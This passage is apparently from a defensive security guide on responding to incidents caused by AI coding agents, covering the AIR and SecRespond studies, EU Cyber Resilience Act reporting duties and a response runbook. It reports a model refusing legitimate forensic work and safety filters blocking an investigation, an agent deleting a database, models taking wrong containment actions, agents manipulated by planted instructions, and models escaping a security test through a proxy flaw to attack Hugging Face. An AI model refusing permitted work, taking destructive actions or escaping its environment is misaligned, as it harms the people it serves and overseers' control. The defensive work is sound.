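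An incident record should therefore have separate entries for why the action was possible and why the agent took it. A team can usually answer the first question from its access settings and fix the access at once. Answering the second may take days of repeated runs, and the agent should not get its old permissions back while those runs continue.

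## AIR and SecRespond: tests of automated response

Testing why an agent did something can take days, but the agent can delete a database in seconds, so part of the response has to run without waiting for a person. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company used its own AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

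Repairing damage safely is harder than reading a log quickly. Two studies from 2026 tested how much software can do beyond reading logs. AIR handles known kinds of failure while the agent is still working, and SecRespond tests whether a model can investigate a machine after an attack.

### How AIR works inside the agent's loop

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that intervenes in an agent's loop after each tool call and before each new action. Developers write its rules in plain English. Each rule specifies the tool that activates it, what counts as an incident, and how to respond.

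In the researchers' example, somebody asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file, the list of the machine's user accounts, into a temporary folder. AIR then takes these steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the agent has just used, here a Python interpreter.
2. It has the agent compare the rule's description, "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory", with the state of the folder and the latest steps.
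3. The description fits, so the agent deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and abandons the original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule from the details of the incident. This one blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into user folders.
5. In later tasks, the agent checks each plan against the new rule before it uses a tool.

Deleting the copy immediately contains the leak but destroys evidence. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining a harmful item and recording what it affected before deleting it. An AIR rule could quarantine the copy by moving it to a locked folder.

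### AIR's results for coding agents

Xiao and colleagues tested a coding agent, an agent in a simulated household and an agent that uses a web browser, all running GPT-5. The coding agent received 750 risky tasks in 25 categories, with one handwritten rule per category. It caused an incident in 567 tasks and refused or failed the rest. AIR detected 542 of the incidents (96 per cent) and produced a rule that prevented a repeat in 535 (94 per cent).

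AIR detected and repaired all 28 installations of untrusted software among the incidents. However, it checks for an incident only after a command has finished. For the coding agent, the check took 7 seconds on average and the repair another 10.5, by which time a malicious install script could have sent a developer's keys to an attacker.

The researchers scored repair in only seven of the 25 categories, and AIR succeeded in all 122 incidents in those seven. They excluded the other 18 as irreversible, including those in which the agent had written vulnerable code, so the study provides no evidence that AIR can repair a vulnerability. The exclusion is odd, because developers can easily edit code that nobody has run or merged.

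The researchers ran 100 of the coding tasks three times to see whether the new rules prevented later incidents. Incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. But each round used the same tasks, all of them risky, so a rule that blocked almost everything would have scored just as well.

That makes false alarms important, but Xiao and colleagues measured them only for the other two agents. AIR raised none in 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its tasks. Zero false alarms in 50 tasks is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. AIR also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer. Neither figure is known for the coding agent, which may often have good reasons to copy files and install packages.

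Without written repair instructions, the household agent's repair rate fell from 92 to 81 per cent and the browser agent's from 98 to 77. Rules written by GPT-5 worked less well, and detection for the coding agent fell to 85 per cent. Across the three agents, some generated rules were too narrow or too vague, and some called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers want people to check such rules. They also warn that AIR depends on the agent's own reasoning, and suggest that it pass uncertain cases to a person.

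### SecRespond's ten compromised servers

AIR starts with a description of what might go wrong, but *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models much less help. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, set up ten cloud servers, attacked each one over a network and saved a read-only copy of its disk. They gave 23 models these copies, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attackers' actions had triggered alerts, so the models had to find traces of the rest on the disks.

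Each model had to write a progress record, reports on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the insecure settings, and a repair plan. It did not carry out the plan. Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, graded all the work against 280 checkpoints. They graded detection on whether the model identified the problem, the evidence and the cause, and planning on whether the proposed repair was correct and complete. In a sample, their scores closely matched those of a security expert.

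One server, called NPM-Worm, resembles the package attacks on developers. The attacker made it install a malicious npm package, which released a worm that stole credentials and infected another project. These are the percentage scores for six of the models:

| Model | Detection, all servers | Repair plan, all servers | Detection, NPM-Worm | Repair plan, NPM-Worm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0 (nine servers) | 65.7 (nine servers) | Refused | Refused |
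| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 | 81.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 | 84.9 | 48.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 31.5 | 43.0 | 11.5 |

None of the 23 models found every problem and planned every repair on even one server, and all of them scored lower for planning than for detection. A typical plan stopped the malicious process or deleted its file, but omitted later steps such as replacing stolen credentials or checking that the company's own services still ran.

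On the NPM-Worm server, most models found the malicious package and planned to remove it. They often missed a disguised background service and a login script that restarted the malware. Most also recommended replacing the leaked credentials without explaining what to do for each type. This could easily leave a leaked credential working, as happened at Grafana.

The models were still much better than a conventional disk scanner at detecting the methods malware uses to persist, scoring 58.8 per cent on average against the scanner's 2.1 per cent. A team can therefore use a model's findings to start the clean-up, but shouldn't treat them as a complete list.

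Models also did better with a written procedure. When Wang and colleagues supplied general procedures from a professional response team, GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26 to 83 per cent. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 11 or 12 percentage points on two other servers, probably because it stopped looking when it finished the procedure. Anyone who gives a model a procedure should also tell it to search beyond the listed items.

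### Comparing the scores, and newer models

AIR's 96 per cent and SecRespond's 79 per cent come from different tasks, so they do not show that AIR investigates better. AIR checked one recent action against a rule written for that kind of incident, while the models in SecRespond had to search a whole disk without a description of what to look for. A company could use rules like AIR's to stop a familiar mistake within seconds, then have a separate model look for whatever the rules missed.

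Wang and colleagues have not published scores for the models released later in 2026, and results on related tasks vary widely. In November, Vals AI (2026), which runs model comparisons, scored GPT-6 Sol at 78 per cent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 76 per cent on finding and patching security bugs. In *SecProbe* (2026), which also tests finding and repairing vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 25 per cent of its runs, and no model passed more than 30 per cent. A run passed only if the repair was complete, and partial scores were much higher. Neither test involves investigating a machine after an attack.

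*STAIR* (2026) tests a response by carrying it out and then replaying the attack to see whether it still works. Its results show that a model can execute its actions successfully without resolving the incident, so a company should replay the attack on a disposable copy before trusting a repair.

### The cost of acting on the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let four models respond to simulated attacks by isolating machines, blocking web domains and resetting accounts. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. But in 45 to 82.5 per cent of the simulations, depending on the model, they also took at least one wrong action. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate and usually acted by the fourth of 15 steps. The test's public leaderboard (OpenSec, 2026) later covered six models, with rates as high as 97.5 per cent.

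Newer models may show more restraint, but an attacker could still plant false evidence to make a responding model shut down healthy systems. In Barnes's tests, planted instructions that fit the situation influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25 per cent of simulations.

### What software can do alone

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a response system built on the principle that a wrong action matters less if somebody can quickly undo it. On its own, the software may take only reversible actions, such as ending a session, and it must supply a script to undo each one. A person must approve permanent actions, such as wiping data or destroying a credential.

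For coding agents, the incidents so far support this division:

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause an agent's session | Software | A person can resume it, and the transcript survives |
| Block merges and releases from the affected project | Software | A false alarm only delays work |
| Block a suspect package at the company's proxy | Software | A person can lift the block |
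| Copy logs and transcripts to separate storage | Software | Copying preserves evidence |
| Isolate a developer's laptop | Software, if it finds a confirmed malicious package | Theft can take seconds, and reconnecting is easy |
| Isolate a production server | A person | A mistake could stop the business |
| Revoke a credential | A person, unless it came from a disposable build machine | Revocation is permanent and may trigger deletion |
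| Delete files, reset branches or rebuild machines | A person | These can destroy evidence and legitimate work |
| Choose which backup to restore | A person | Somebody has to decide which recent work to lose |
| Return an agent's permissions | A person | The cause may still be there |

Reversible actions can still do harm. Pausing an agent halfway through a database change may leave the database unusable, and an attacker who could trigger repeated false alarms might stop all development. The software should therefore alert a person whenever it acts, and the company should limit how many laptops the software can isolate before someone reviews the evidence.

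Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can cause new problems. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may send a payment twice or restore a revoked permission. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) adds that a rollback may bring malware back into a project while the agent still remembers removing it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that recovery also involves choosing which safe state to aim for, and that choice depends on which losses the company can accept.

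SecRespond had models label each repair to its Windows servers as automatic, needing approval or blocked. It also barred them from writing commands that would lock administrators out. Companies could use the same labels, but people should assign them to types of action in advance, because a model that misjudges a repair may also mislabel it.

People also make mistakes, as Cline's staff did when they deleted the wrong token, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Barnes compared the models with human responders. Requiring approval helps because it gives someone time to look for information the software lacks, such as a new analysis warning that revoking a token will delete files.

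### Investigating an agent with an agent

AIR relies on the agent that caused an incident to recognise it, repair it and write the rule against it. That may work for an honest mistake. The coding tests used openly risky instructions, but if planted text has manipulated the agent, that text may still be in the session when the agent checks its own work. If an attacker has tampered with the agent's software, the software could skip the check or report a false result.

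SecRespond used a safer arrangement, in which the investigating model worked on a separate machine with a read-only copy of the disk. A company can do the same with a new session that has no credentials and none of the suspect agent's configuration files or memory. A model from another developer may notice different mistakes, although the five models Churilov tested invented some of the same package names.

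SecRespond provides some evidence that models can judge related models fairly. Its three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did not noticeably favour their own developers' models. However, they followed a detailed checklist, and they graded reports rather than explaining their own actions. An agent's account of what it did still needs checking against independent logs, as the Replit case showed.

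Changing the model does not make the evidence safe to read. *StateFence* (2026) tests whether contaminated evidence leads a model to delay isolation or suppress a warning that should go to a person. The company should therefore let an investigating model add warnings but not cancel them.

Responders also need a model that won't refuse the work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on the NPM-Worm server in every attempt. At Hugging Face, the safety filters on commercial models blocked the investigation because the log contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

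*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that the intruders at Hugging Face were models that had escaped from a security test. OpenAI reported that the models got out through an unknown flaw in a package proxy. Responders therefore need a way to cut off an agent's network access without going through the proxy, and should test this cutoff while the agent is running.

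## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: who must be told, and how fast

A company may have to start reporting an incident before its responders have contained it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to send a first warning within 24 hours if attackers exploit a flaw in a product or a severe incident threatens its security. The deadline is the same whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code.

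### Which companies and products the Act covers

The reporting duties began on schedule on 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its reporting platform the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Most of the Act's other rules start on 11 December 2027. At launch, the deadlines were those in the original law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A later correction, *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), changed only the law's title.

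The reporting duty falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. It also applies to small companies and companies outside the EU. It covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before 11 September, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law-firm article on Mondaq.

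The Act covers a website only if it supports a product. If the online shop with the invoice feature sells only through its website, it has no duty under the Act to report a flaw there. If the shop also offers a phone app, the Act covers both the app and the server software that the shop wrote to make it work. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an insurer whose app runs on Amazon's cloud. The insurer would have to report an incident affecting the app, but not one affecting Amazon's own infrastructure.

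The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody monetises. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have limited duties from 11 December 2027. The early start in September applied to Article 14, which covers manufacturers, and not to Article 24, which sets out the stewards' duties. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists stewards alongside manufacturers without mentioning the later date.

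### The two kinds of event

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited, and must be reported, once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's permission. If the company fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, the Act requires no report, however serious the flaw. Good-faith research doesn't count as exploitation, so Wiz's test at Snowflake would not have triggered the reporting duty.

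An incident is severe if it could weaken a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems, even if it hasn't harmed anyone yet. The Act's introduction gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel for security updates. The October attack on Cursor's marketplace seems to fit the definition, because it put malicious code on users' machines.

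This second category also covers a malicious package that an agent adds to a shipped product, because the package puts malicious code in the product even if it contains no vulnerability in the usual sense. The company would have to report it without waiting for evidence that anyone had stolen data.

An internal build pipeline is not a product on the market, so a flaw in a workflow file needs no report if nobody has exploited it. Once an attacker has exploited the flaw, the company has to work out what that attacker could reach. A token that can only read internal tickets, like Snowflake's, may not let the attacker affect a product. With a stolen publishing token, like Cline's, the attacker could put malicious code into the next release, and under the Act's wording that possibility is enough to require a report, even if every release so far is clean. Responders need a list of the pipeline's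 credentials for containment, and it also helps them decide whether to report.

### When the 24 hours begin

The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, as the European Commission explained in non-binding guidance in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that the exploitation or severe incident has happened. A customer's complaint, a researcher's email or a news story can prompt that assessment, which the manufacturer must do as soon as possible.

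The deadline can start before the company knows the root cause, the attacker or the full damage. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* gives the example of a customer who reports data theft at 4.30 on a Friday afternoon. If the ticket sits unresolved until Monday, the notification may already be late. The Act doesn't require weekend staffing, and a message that arrives outside business hours doesn't start the deadline while it goes unnoticed. But a company that ignored a researcher's reports for weeks, as Cline did, would struggle to show that it had assessed them promptly.

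Responders should record when each signal arrived, who assessed it and when they became reasonably certain. A company that has to prove it reported on time needs this record because the platform does not store when the company became aware, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

### What is due, and who receives it

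The manufacturer files up to three reports. The first is due within 24 hours after it becomes aware of the problem and the second within 72 hours of that same moment, so the second deadline is two days after the first.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning, within 24 hours | The product and the EU countries where the company knows it is available | The same, and whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
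| Notification, within 72 hours | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the company has done, and what users can do | The nature of the incident, an initial assessment, what the company has done, and what users can do |
| Final report | Severity, impact, any known attacker and details of the fix, within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Severity, impact, likely threat or root cause, and mitigation, within one month of the 72-hour notification |

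A single report goes to both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The CSIRT normally forwards it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. It can delay forwarding it if wider sharing would create a security risk, for example because a fix is due shortly.

The right team to notify is the one in the country where the company mainly makes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026), most companies will probably make these decisions at an engineering site rather than at headquarters. A report sent to the wrong team may be invalid, in which case the company would have to file it again. A company should therefore decide which team to notify before an incident, and write down its reasons.

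ENISA advises companies to register on the reporting platform only when they have something to report, because national teams have to validate each company's representatives. Companies that wait can still report urgently, since a representative can file up to 20 notifications before validation becomes mandatory. They can also choose their representatives and create the necessary EU Login accounts in advance. The first version of the platform accepts reports only through a web form, so response software can prepare the text of a report but has no official interface for submitting it.

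The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the event and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but a CSIRT may inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. The Commission accepts that a notice can leave out technical details that would help other attackers.

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. They can't fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can for missing the later ones. Filing a report does not in itself increase a company's liability, which is a good reason to report doubtful cases.

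### An exploited flaw, day by day

Suppose the online shop has a phone app, and a coding agent writes the server code that lets the app download invoices. The code checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. Anyone with an account can therefore download other people's invoices by changing the invoice number.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the Act requires |
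| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 12 January | The agent's code goes live | No report |
| Thursday 4 February, 10:00 | A customer says that a fraudster quoted their invoice | A prompt assessment |
| Thursday 4 February, 15:00 | Logs show one account downloading thousands of other customers' invoices | The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start |
| Thursday 4 February, 16:00 | The shop switches off invoice downloads | The 14 days for the final report probably start |
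| Friday 5 February, 15:00 | Developers are still looking for the cause | Early warning due |
| Sunday 7 February, 15:00 | Developers have found the missing check | 72-hour notification due |
| Wednesday 10 February | The shop releases a fix and restores downloads | No separate report, but users may need new advice |
| Monday 15 February | A session transcript shows that the agent wrote the code | No separate report |
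| Thursday 18 February | The shop has finished its review | Final report due |

The final report is due on 18 February because the Act counts from when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, and switching off the feature probably qualifies. If the shop counted from the fix instead and reported by 24 February, it would risk missing the deadline. The shop should also warn affected customers as soon as it can, without waiting for the fix.

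The discovery on 15 February does not change the deadlines. The Act's reporting rules do not distinguish between human-written and AI-written code, and ENISA's form has no field for AI involvement. The shop is responsible as the manufacturer of its app. The agent's vendor would have its own duty if the problem were in a product it makes, such as a coding agent that attackers had exploited.

In its final report on a severe incident, the manufacturer must give the likely type of threat or root cause, so it should explain if planted text manipulated its coding agent. If the evidence is inconclusive, as in the Snowflake case, the manufacturer can report what it knows and still file on time.

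### When personal data is involved

The stolen invoices also trigger obligations under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay. The shop's notice to the authority would therefore be due at about the same time as its second report under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it goes to a different authority and has to describe the people and records affected.

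The GDPR can apply where the Cyber Resilience Act does not, because it covers websites and internal systems, and its definition of a breach includes accidental loss as well as theft. If a company's agent deleted customer records, as the agent on Replit deleted business contacts, the company might have to notify the authority even though no attacker was involved and no product was affected.

In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. A company should plan for 72 hours until it has confirmed that such a change is in force.

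### When the AI Act applies

Most incidents caused by coding agents fall outside the duty to report serious incidents in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. That duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and general programming is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The harm must also be serious, such as a death, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The faulty invoice download would not qualify. If a coding agent changed a recruitment system so that it unlawfully rejected women, the system's provider might have to report the incident.

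The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, so providers need to check which dates now apply to their type of system.

### Notices that the response needs anyway

A company can meet every legal deadline and still leave a malicious package available for others to install. Some of the people who can stop that are outside the reporting system. Each needs different information:

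| Recipient | What the recipient can do | What to send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package registry | Remove the package and suspend the account that published it | Exact names and versions, publication times, file hashes, and the code or behaviour that shows the package is malicious |
| Agent's vendor | Preserve records, check whether other customers are affected, and correct its product | Account and session identifiers, times with the time zone, model and software versions, and the text that misled the agent |
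| Downstream users | Find and clean affected machines | Affected versions, the exposure window, how to check, and what to do in which order |
| Readers of a public advisory, including security scanners | Block the package or install the fix | Package identifiers and version ranges in a machine-readable format, severity, and the fixed version if there is one |

Responders should report a malicious package to the registry first, because people may still be installing it. Even the package's owner may need the registry's help, as TanStack did when npm would not let it withdraw most of the malicious versions. Responders should tell the agent's vendor the same day, before any session records expire, but they must remove any passwords and keys from a transcript before sending it. If the agent got the bad package name from a skill or documentation, they should also tell the maintainer of that source,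 or other agents will keep following it.

The notice should instruct users to update and list what may remain afterwards, such as PromptMink's SSH key. If the malware may be monitoring their credentials, as in the TanStack attack, the notice should instruct them to isolate the machine before revoking those credentials.

The company should publish an advisory about a malicious package immediately, because the attackers already know about it and everyone else needs to block it. If a vulnerability isn't being exploited, the company should normally tell the code's maintainer privately and publish once a fix exists. If attackers are already exploiting an unfixed flaw, the company should immediately tell users how to protect themselves, but it can withhold details of how the attack works.

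From 11 December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to report a flaw in a component to whoever makes or maintains the component, and to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed. That information must cover the affected product, the flaw's impact and severity, and how users can remedy it. Companies can use the same list for their advisories now. They should also date every revision and state what changed, so that readers know when to repeat a search.

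## A runbook drawn from the cases

The Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reports but leaves the order of the technical work to the company. The main evidence for that order comes from the incidents themselves:

| Incident | Trigger | Agent's role | Exposure window | First effective containment step | What the response missed | What remained unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
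| Snowflake's workflow | Vulnerability | Unknown | 18 to 24 June 2026 | Restoring the safe workflow | Nothing known, though the token worked for a day after the repair | Whether an AI tool helped to write the unsafe lines |
| PromptMink in openpaw-graveyard | Compromised dependency | Listed as co-author of the commit | From 28 February 2026, with no published end | None published | npm had removed an earlier payload but left the outer package | Who chose the package |
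| react-codeshift | Package name that nobody had published | A model invented the name | No malicious package, but the name was free for 89 days | A researcher registering the name | Copies of the command in 237 repositories | Whether agents or people ran it |
| Cline | Unsafe workflow, then a stolen token | Probably manipulated | 21 December 2025 to 17 February 2026 | Removing the workflow | One npm token | How the thief got the token |
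| TanStack worm at Grafana Labs | Compromised dependency | None reported | 11 to 17 May 2026 | Suspending GitHub applications | One bot's credential, in the first response | Which secrets the malware read |
| Miasma at Azure/durabletask | Malicious agent configuration files | Its settings could start the malware | A few hours on 5 June 2026 | GitHub disabling the repository | Perhaps a credential stolen in May | Whether the attacker used an old theft or a new one |
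| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | Tampered agent software | Its extension carried the malware | About 11 hours on 29 October 2026 | Removing the extension from the marketplace | One malicious version, in the first notice | How many of up to 5,000 users it infected |
| Replit | Destructive command | Its own error | One day in July 2025 | Restoring the database | The rollback feature, at first | Why the agent ran the command |

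None of these first steps required knowing what part an agent had played. The comparison is biased towards incidents that outsiders noticed and leaves out any that companies caught early and never announced.

### How the six assumptions fared

The least reliable assumption was that an incident ends when the malicious component is removed. PromptMink's later versions left an SSH key behind, the tampered Claude Code extension left startup scripts, and Miasma left hooks that uninstalling a package doesn't remove. The assumption came closest to holding at Snowflake, where nobody has reported anything left over after the company repaired the workflow and replaced the token.

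A team can't tell whether a bad change is an isolated flaw until it searches for others. In the react-codeshift case, a single commit spread a bad command to hundreds of repositories, and in the ETH Zurich experiment, agents copied insecure code already in the project. At Cline, an audit of 58 days of releases found only one that was unauthorised.

Containment should start from a list of credentials rather than a suspect, because responders can revoke a token without knowing who holds it. Playbooks assume that responders can identify whoever is responsible and cut off their access. Identification failed at Snowflake, where Wiz blamed the wrong author, and at Cline, where nobody has publicly named the thief, but neither company needed it to cut off access. Cline and Grafana failed to cut off access because each overlooked a credential.

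Snowflake's own logs were good enough to match every suspicious query to Wiz. Such logs are much weaker evidence of why an agent acted. Nobody has published a complete session record for PromptMink, Cline or Replit.

Responders should try to reproduce a failure, but the problem may still exist even if the failure doesn't recur. Khan tested a planted instruction in a copy of Cline's repository, and it fooled Claude every time. Spracklen and colleagues had less success reproducing failures, since many invented package names never reappeared.

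The TanStack worm's code includes a file-deleting program that means revoking credentials first can be harmful, though no victim has confirmed losing files. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) overstated the danger by warning that this program was running on any machine with an affected package. At Cline, Grafana and Nx, the harm came from stolen credentials that still worked. The cases support isolating a laptop before revoking its credentials, but they don't justify revoking them slowly.

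### Preparation

The runbook needs a few named owners. An incident lead makes the decisions, a platform engineer controls the build pipeline and accounts, and a security analyst investigates. The code owner is the developer responsible for the affected code. A legal lead handles reports to authorities. One person can hold several of these roles.

| What to prepare | Owner | Action | Reason | Completion test |
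| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Platform engineer | List every agent, where it runs, which files configure it, and which credentials and caches it can reach | Responders can't stop an agent they don't know about | Starting from a random agent commit, somebody can find the machine, account and configuration within ten minutes |
| Identities | Platform engineer | Give each agent its own account and short-lived credentials | Responders can then disable the agent without locking out a developer | Disabling the account stops that agent and nothing else |
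| Records | Security analyst | Send transcripts and tool-call logs to storage that agents can't change, and count the retention period from the merge | Snowflake's unsafe commit waited almost ten months before it went live | Somebody retrieves the transcript for the oldest change that the policy covers |
| Stop controls | Incident lead | Set up two independent ways to stop each agent, and practise using them | One control may fail, or the attacker may control it | A drill measures the time from the order to the agent's last action |

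The inventory should cover the build pipeline as well as software packages. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), guidance from Google and its security company Mandiant, recommends listing every outside component that the pipeline runs and linking each one to the software images it helps build. A team could then see at once which of its builds used a compromised component.

Separate accounts identify who made a commit more reliably than the author's name, which can be faked. JFrog's *IronWorm* describes a search that found 14 commits by another worm under the same false "claude" address that TanStack's attacker had used. Responders should go by the account that pushed a commit, which GitHub records separately from the author's name.

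Short-lived credentials reduce the damage when responders overlook one. Vanderlee and Carrera suggest a seven-day limit for developers' access tokens. A similar limit on npm tokens could have prevented the unauthorised Cline release. Cline removed the unsafe workflow on 9 February, so a seven-day token stolen through it would have expired by 16 February, a day before the release. Khan also advised Cline to publish its nightly versions under a different package name and publisher, so that a stolen nightly token couldn't be used to release the ordinary version.

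To stop an agent, Dehghantanha suggests revoking its credentials, blocking its network access at the proxy, freezing its task queue and shutting down its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Freezing the queue is the easiest to undo. Shutting down the sandbox can destroy evidence unless someone has saved a snapshot, and blocking access at the proxy may not work if the agent has found a way around it, as happened before the Hugging Face intrusion. Drills should therefore check what the logs recorded as well as how quickly the agent stopped. Thoughtworks recommends including engineering, platform and security staff in these drills.

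Preventive settings need testing too. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that some older package managers silently ignore the minimum-age setting for new packages. A team can check the setting by trying to install a harmless package published that day. A working 24-hour minimum would have kept out the malicious versions of axios in March 2026, because npm removed them within three hours.

### The runbook in order

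| Step | Owner | Action | Reason | Completion test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Triage | Incident lead | Record the time, the trigger and the agent's likely role, and set the severity | The trigger decides which machines and credentials need attention | The record has a trigger and a severity, even if the role is "unknown" |
| 2. Stop | Platform engineer | Pause the agent's sessions and scheduled runs, and block merges and releases | Another run could repeat the damage or overwrite evidence | The logs show no new agent actions, and a test merge fails |
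| 3. Preserve | Security analyst | Copy transcripts, branches, lockfiles, caches and logs, and ask vendors to keep their records | Clean-up and short retention periods destroy evidence | A second person can open the copies, and their hashes match |
| 4. Isolate | Security analyst | Disconnect every machine that may have run malicious code, but leave it switched on | This stops further theft and keeps the contents of memory | The machine can't reach the internet or the company network |
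| 5. Revoke | Platform engineer | Revoke exposed credentials from a clean machine | Stolen credentials keep working after a repair | Each old credential worked before revocation and fails afterwards |
| 6. Scope | Security analyst | Search by dependency, by time and by repeated error | The first report rarely covers everything | Every project, machine and release in the search has a result, and none is "unknown" |
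| 7. Repair | Code owner | Restore a known-good version or write a fix | A partial fix leaves the cause in place | A test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and somebody other than the fix's author has reviewed it |
| 8. Rebuild agent state | Platform engineer | Replace settings, skills, plugins, memory and caches with known-good copies | A new model would read the same bad instructions | The project passes the six-question test from the Miasma case |
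| 9. Notify | Legal lead | Send the required reports and warn anyone who can limit the harm | Other people may still be installing the package or using the flawed product | The file contains every report, the time it went out and any acknowledgement |
| 10. Return to service | Incident lead | Restore the agent's permissions in stages | The cause may still be there | The incident lead has evidence for every condition listed below |
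| 11. Review | Incident lead | Correct the controls that failed and add the incident to the team's tests | The same conditions could produce another incident | Every correction has an owner and a date, and a drill has tested the new controls |

Notification appears late in the table because some notices need the results of the search. The legal deadlines apply whether or not the search is finished, so the legal lead should join at triage and send the first warning as soon as it is due.

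Scheduled runs are easy to forget in step 2. Cline's nightly release workflow started automatically at about 2 a.m. UTC, so pausing only the agents that people were using would not have stopped it. Responders should also stop jobs that start when somebody opens an issue, pushes code or merges a pull request.

### Where the triggers branch

The three triggers need different work in steps 2 and 4 to 7:

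| Step | Vulnerability | Compromised dependency | Weakened protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2. Stop | Also switch off the affected feature, or restore the previous version | Also block the package at the company's proxy | Also restore the previous setting |
| 4. Isolate | Only machines that an attacker may have reached | Every machine that installed or ran the package | Machines that ran something the old setting would have blocked |
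| 5. Revoke | Credentials that the flaw exposed | Every credential that those machines could use | Credentials that the protection guarded |
| 6. Scope | Access logs and similar code elsewhere | The whole dependency tree on every branch | Everything that got through while the protection was weak |
| 7. Repair | A fix that covers the code the agent copied | A clean version, a permanent block on the bad name, and rebuilt machines | A named person's decision on the correct setting |

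An incident can move from one column to another. If an agent approves an install script that npm had blocked, responders start in the right-hand column. If the script turns out to be malicious, they switch to the middle one and isolate the machines that ran it.

If the agent made the mistake on its own, responders should also look for similar errors. If somebody manipulated it, they should look for planted text, and if an attacker tampered with its software, they should look for every machine that loaded that software. If they don't know which of these happened, they should plan for tampered software until logs from outside the agent rule it out.

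### Setting the severity

Four questions are enough to set a severity on the first day. The incident lead counts how many answers belong in the "high" column, and treats an unknown answer as high until somebody has evidence:

| Question | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privileges: what could the agent, the code or a stolen credential do? | Read or change test material | Read secrets, publish software or change live systems |
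| Reach: who or what could it affect? | One unmerged branch or one person's test system | Customers, several teams or a shared pipeline |
| Exploitability: what would it take for harm to happen, or happen again? | Access that only a few trusted employees have | A free account, an ordinary agent run, or nothing because the malware has already run |
| Reversibility: can the team undo the harm? | Yes, and somebody has tested how | No, or nobody has tried |

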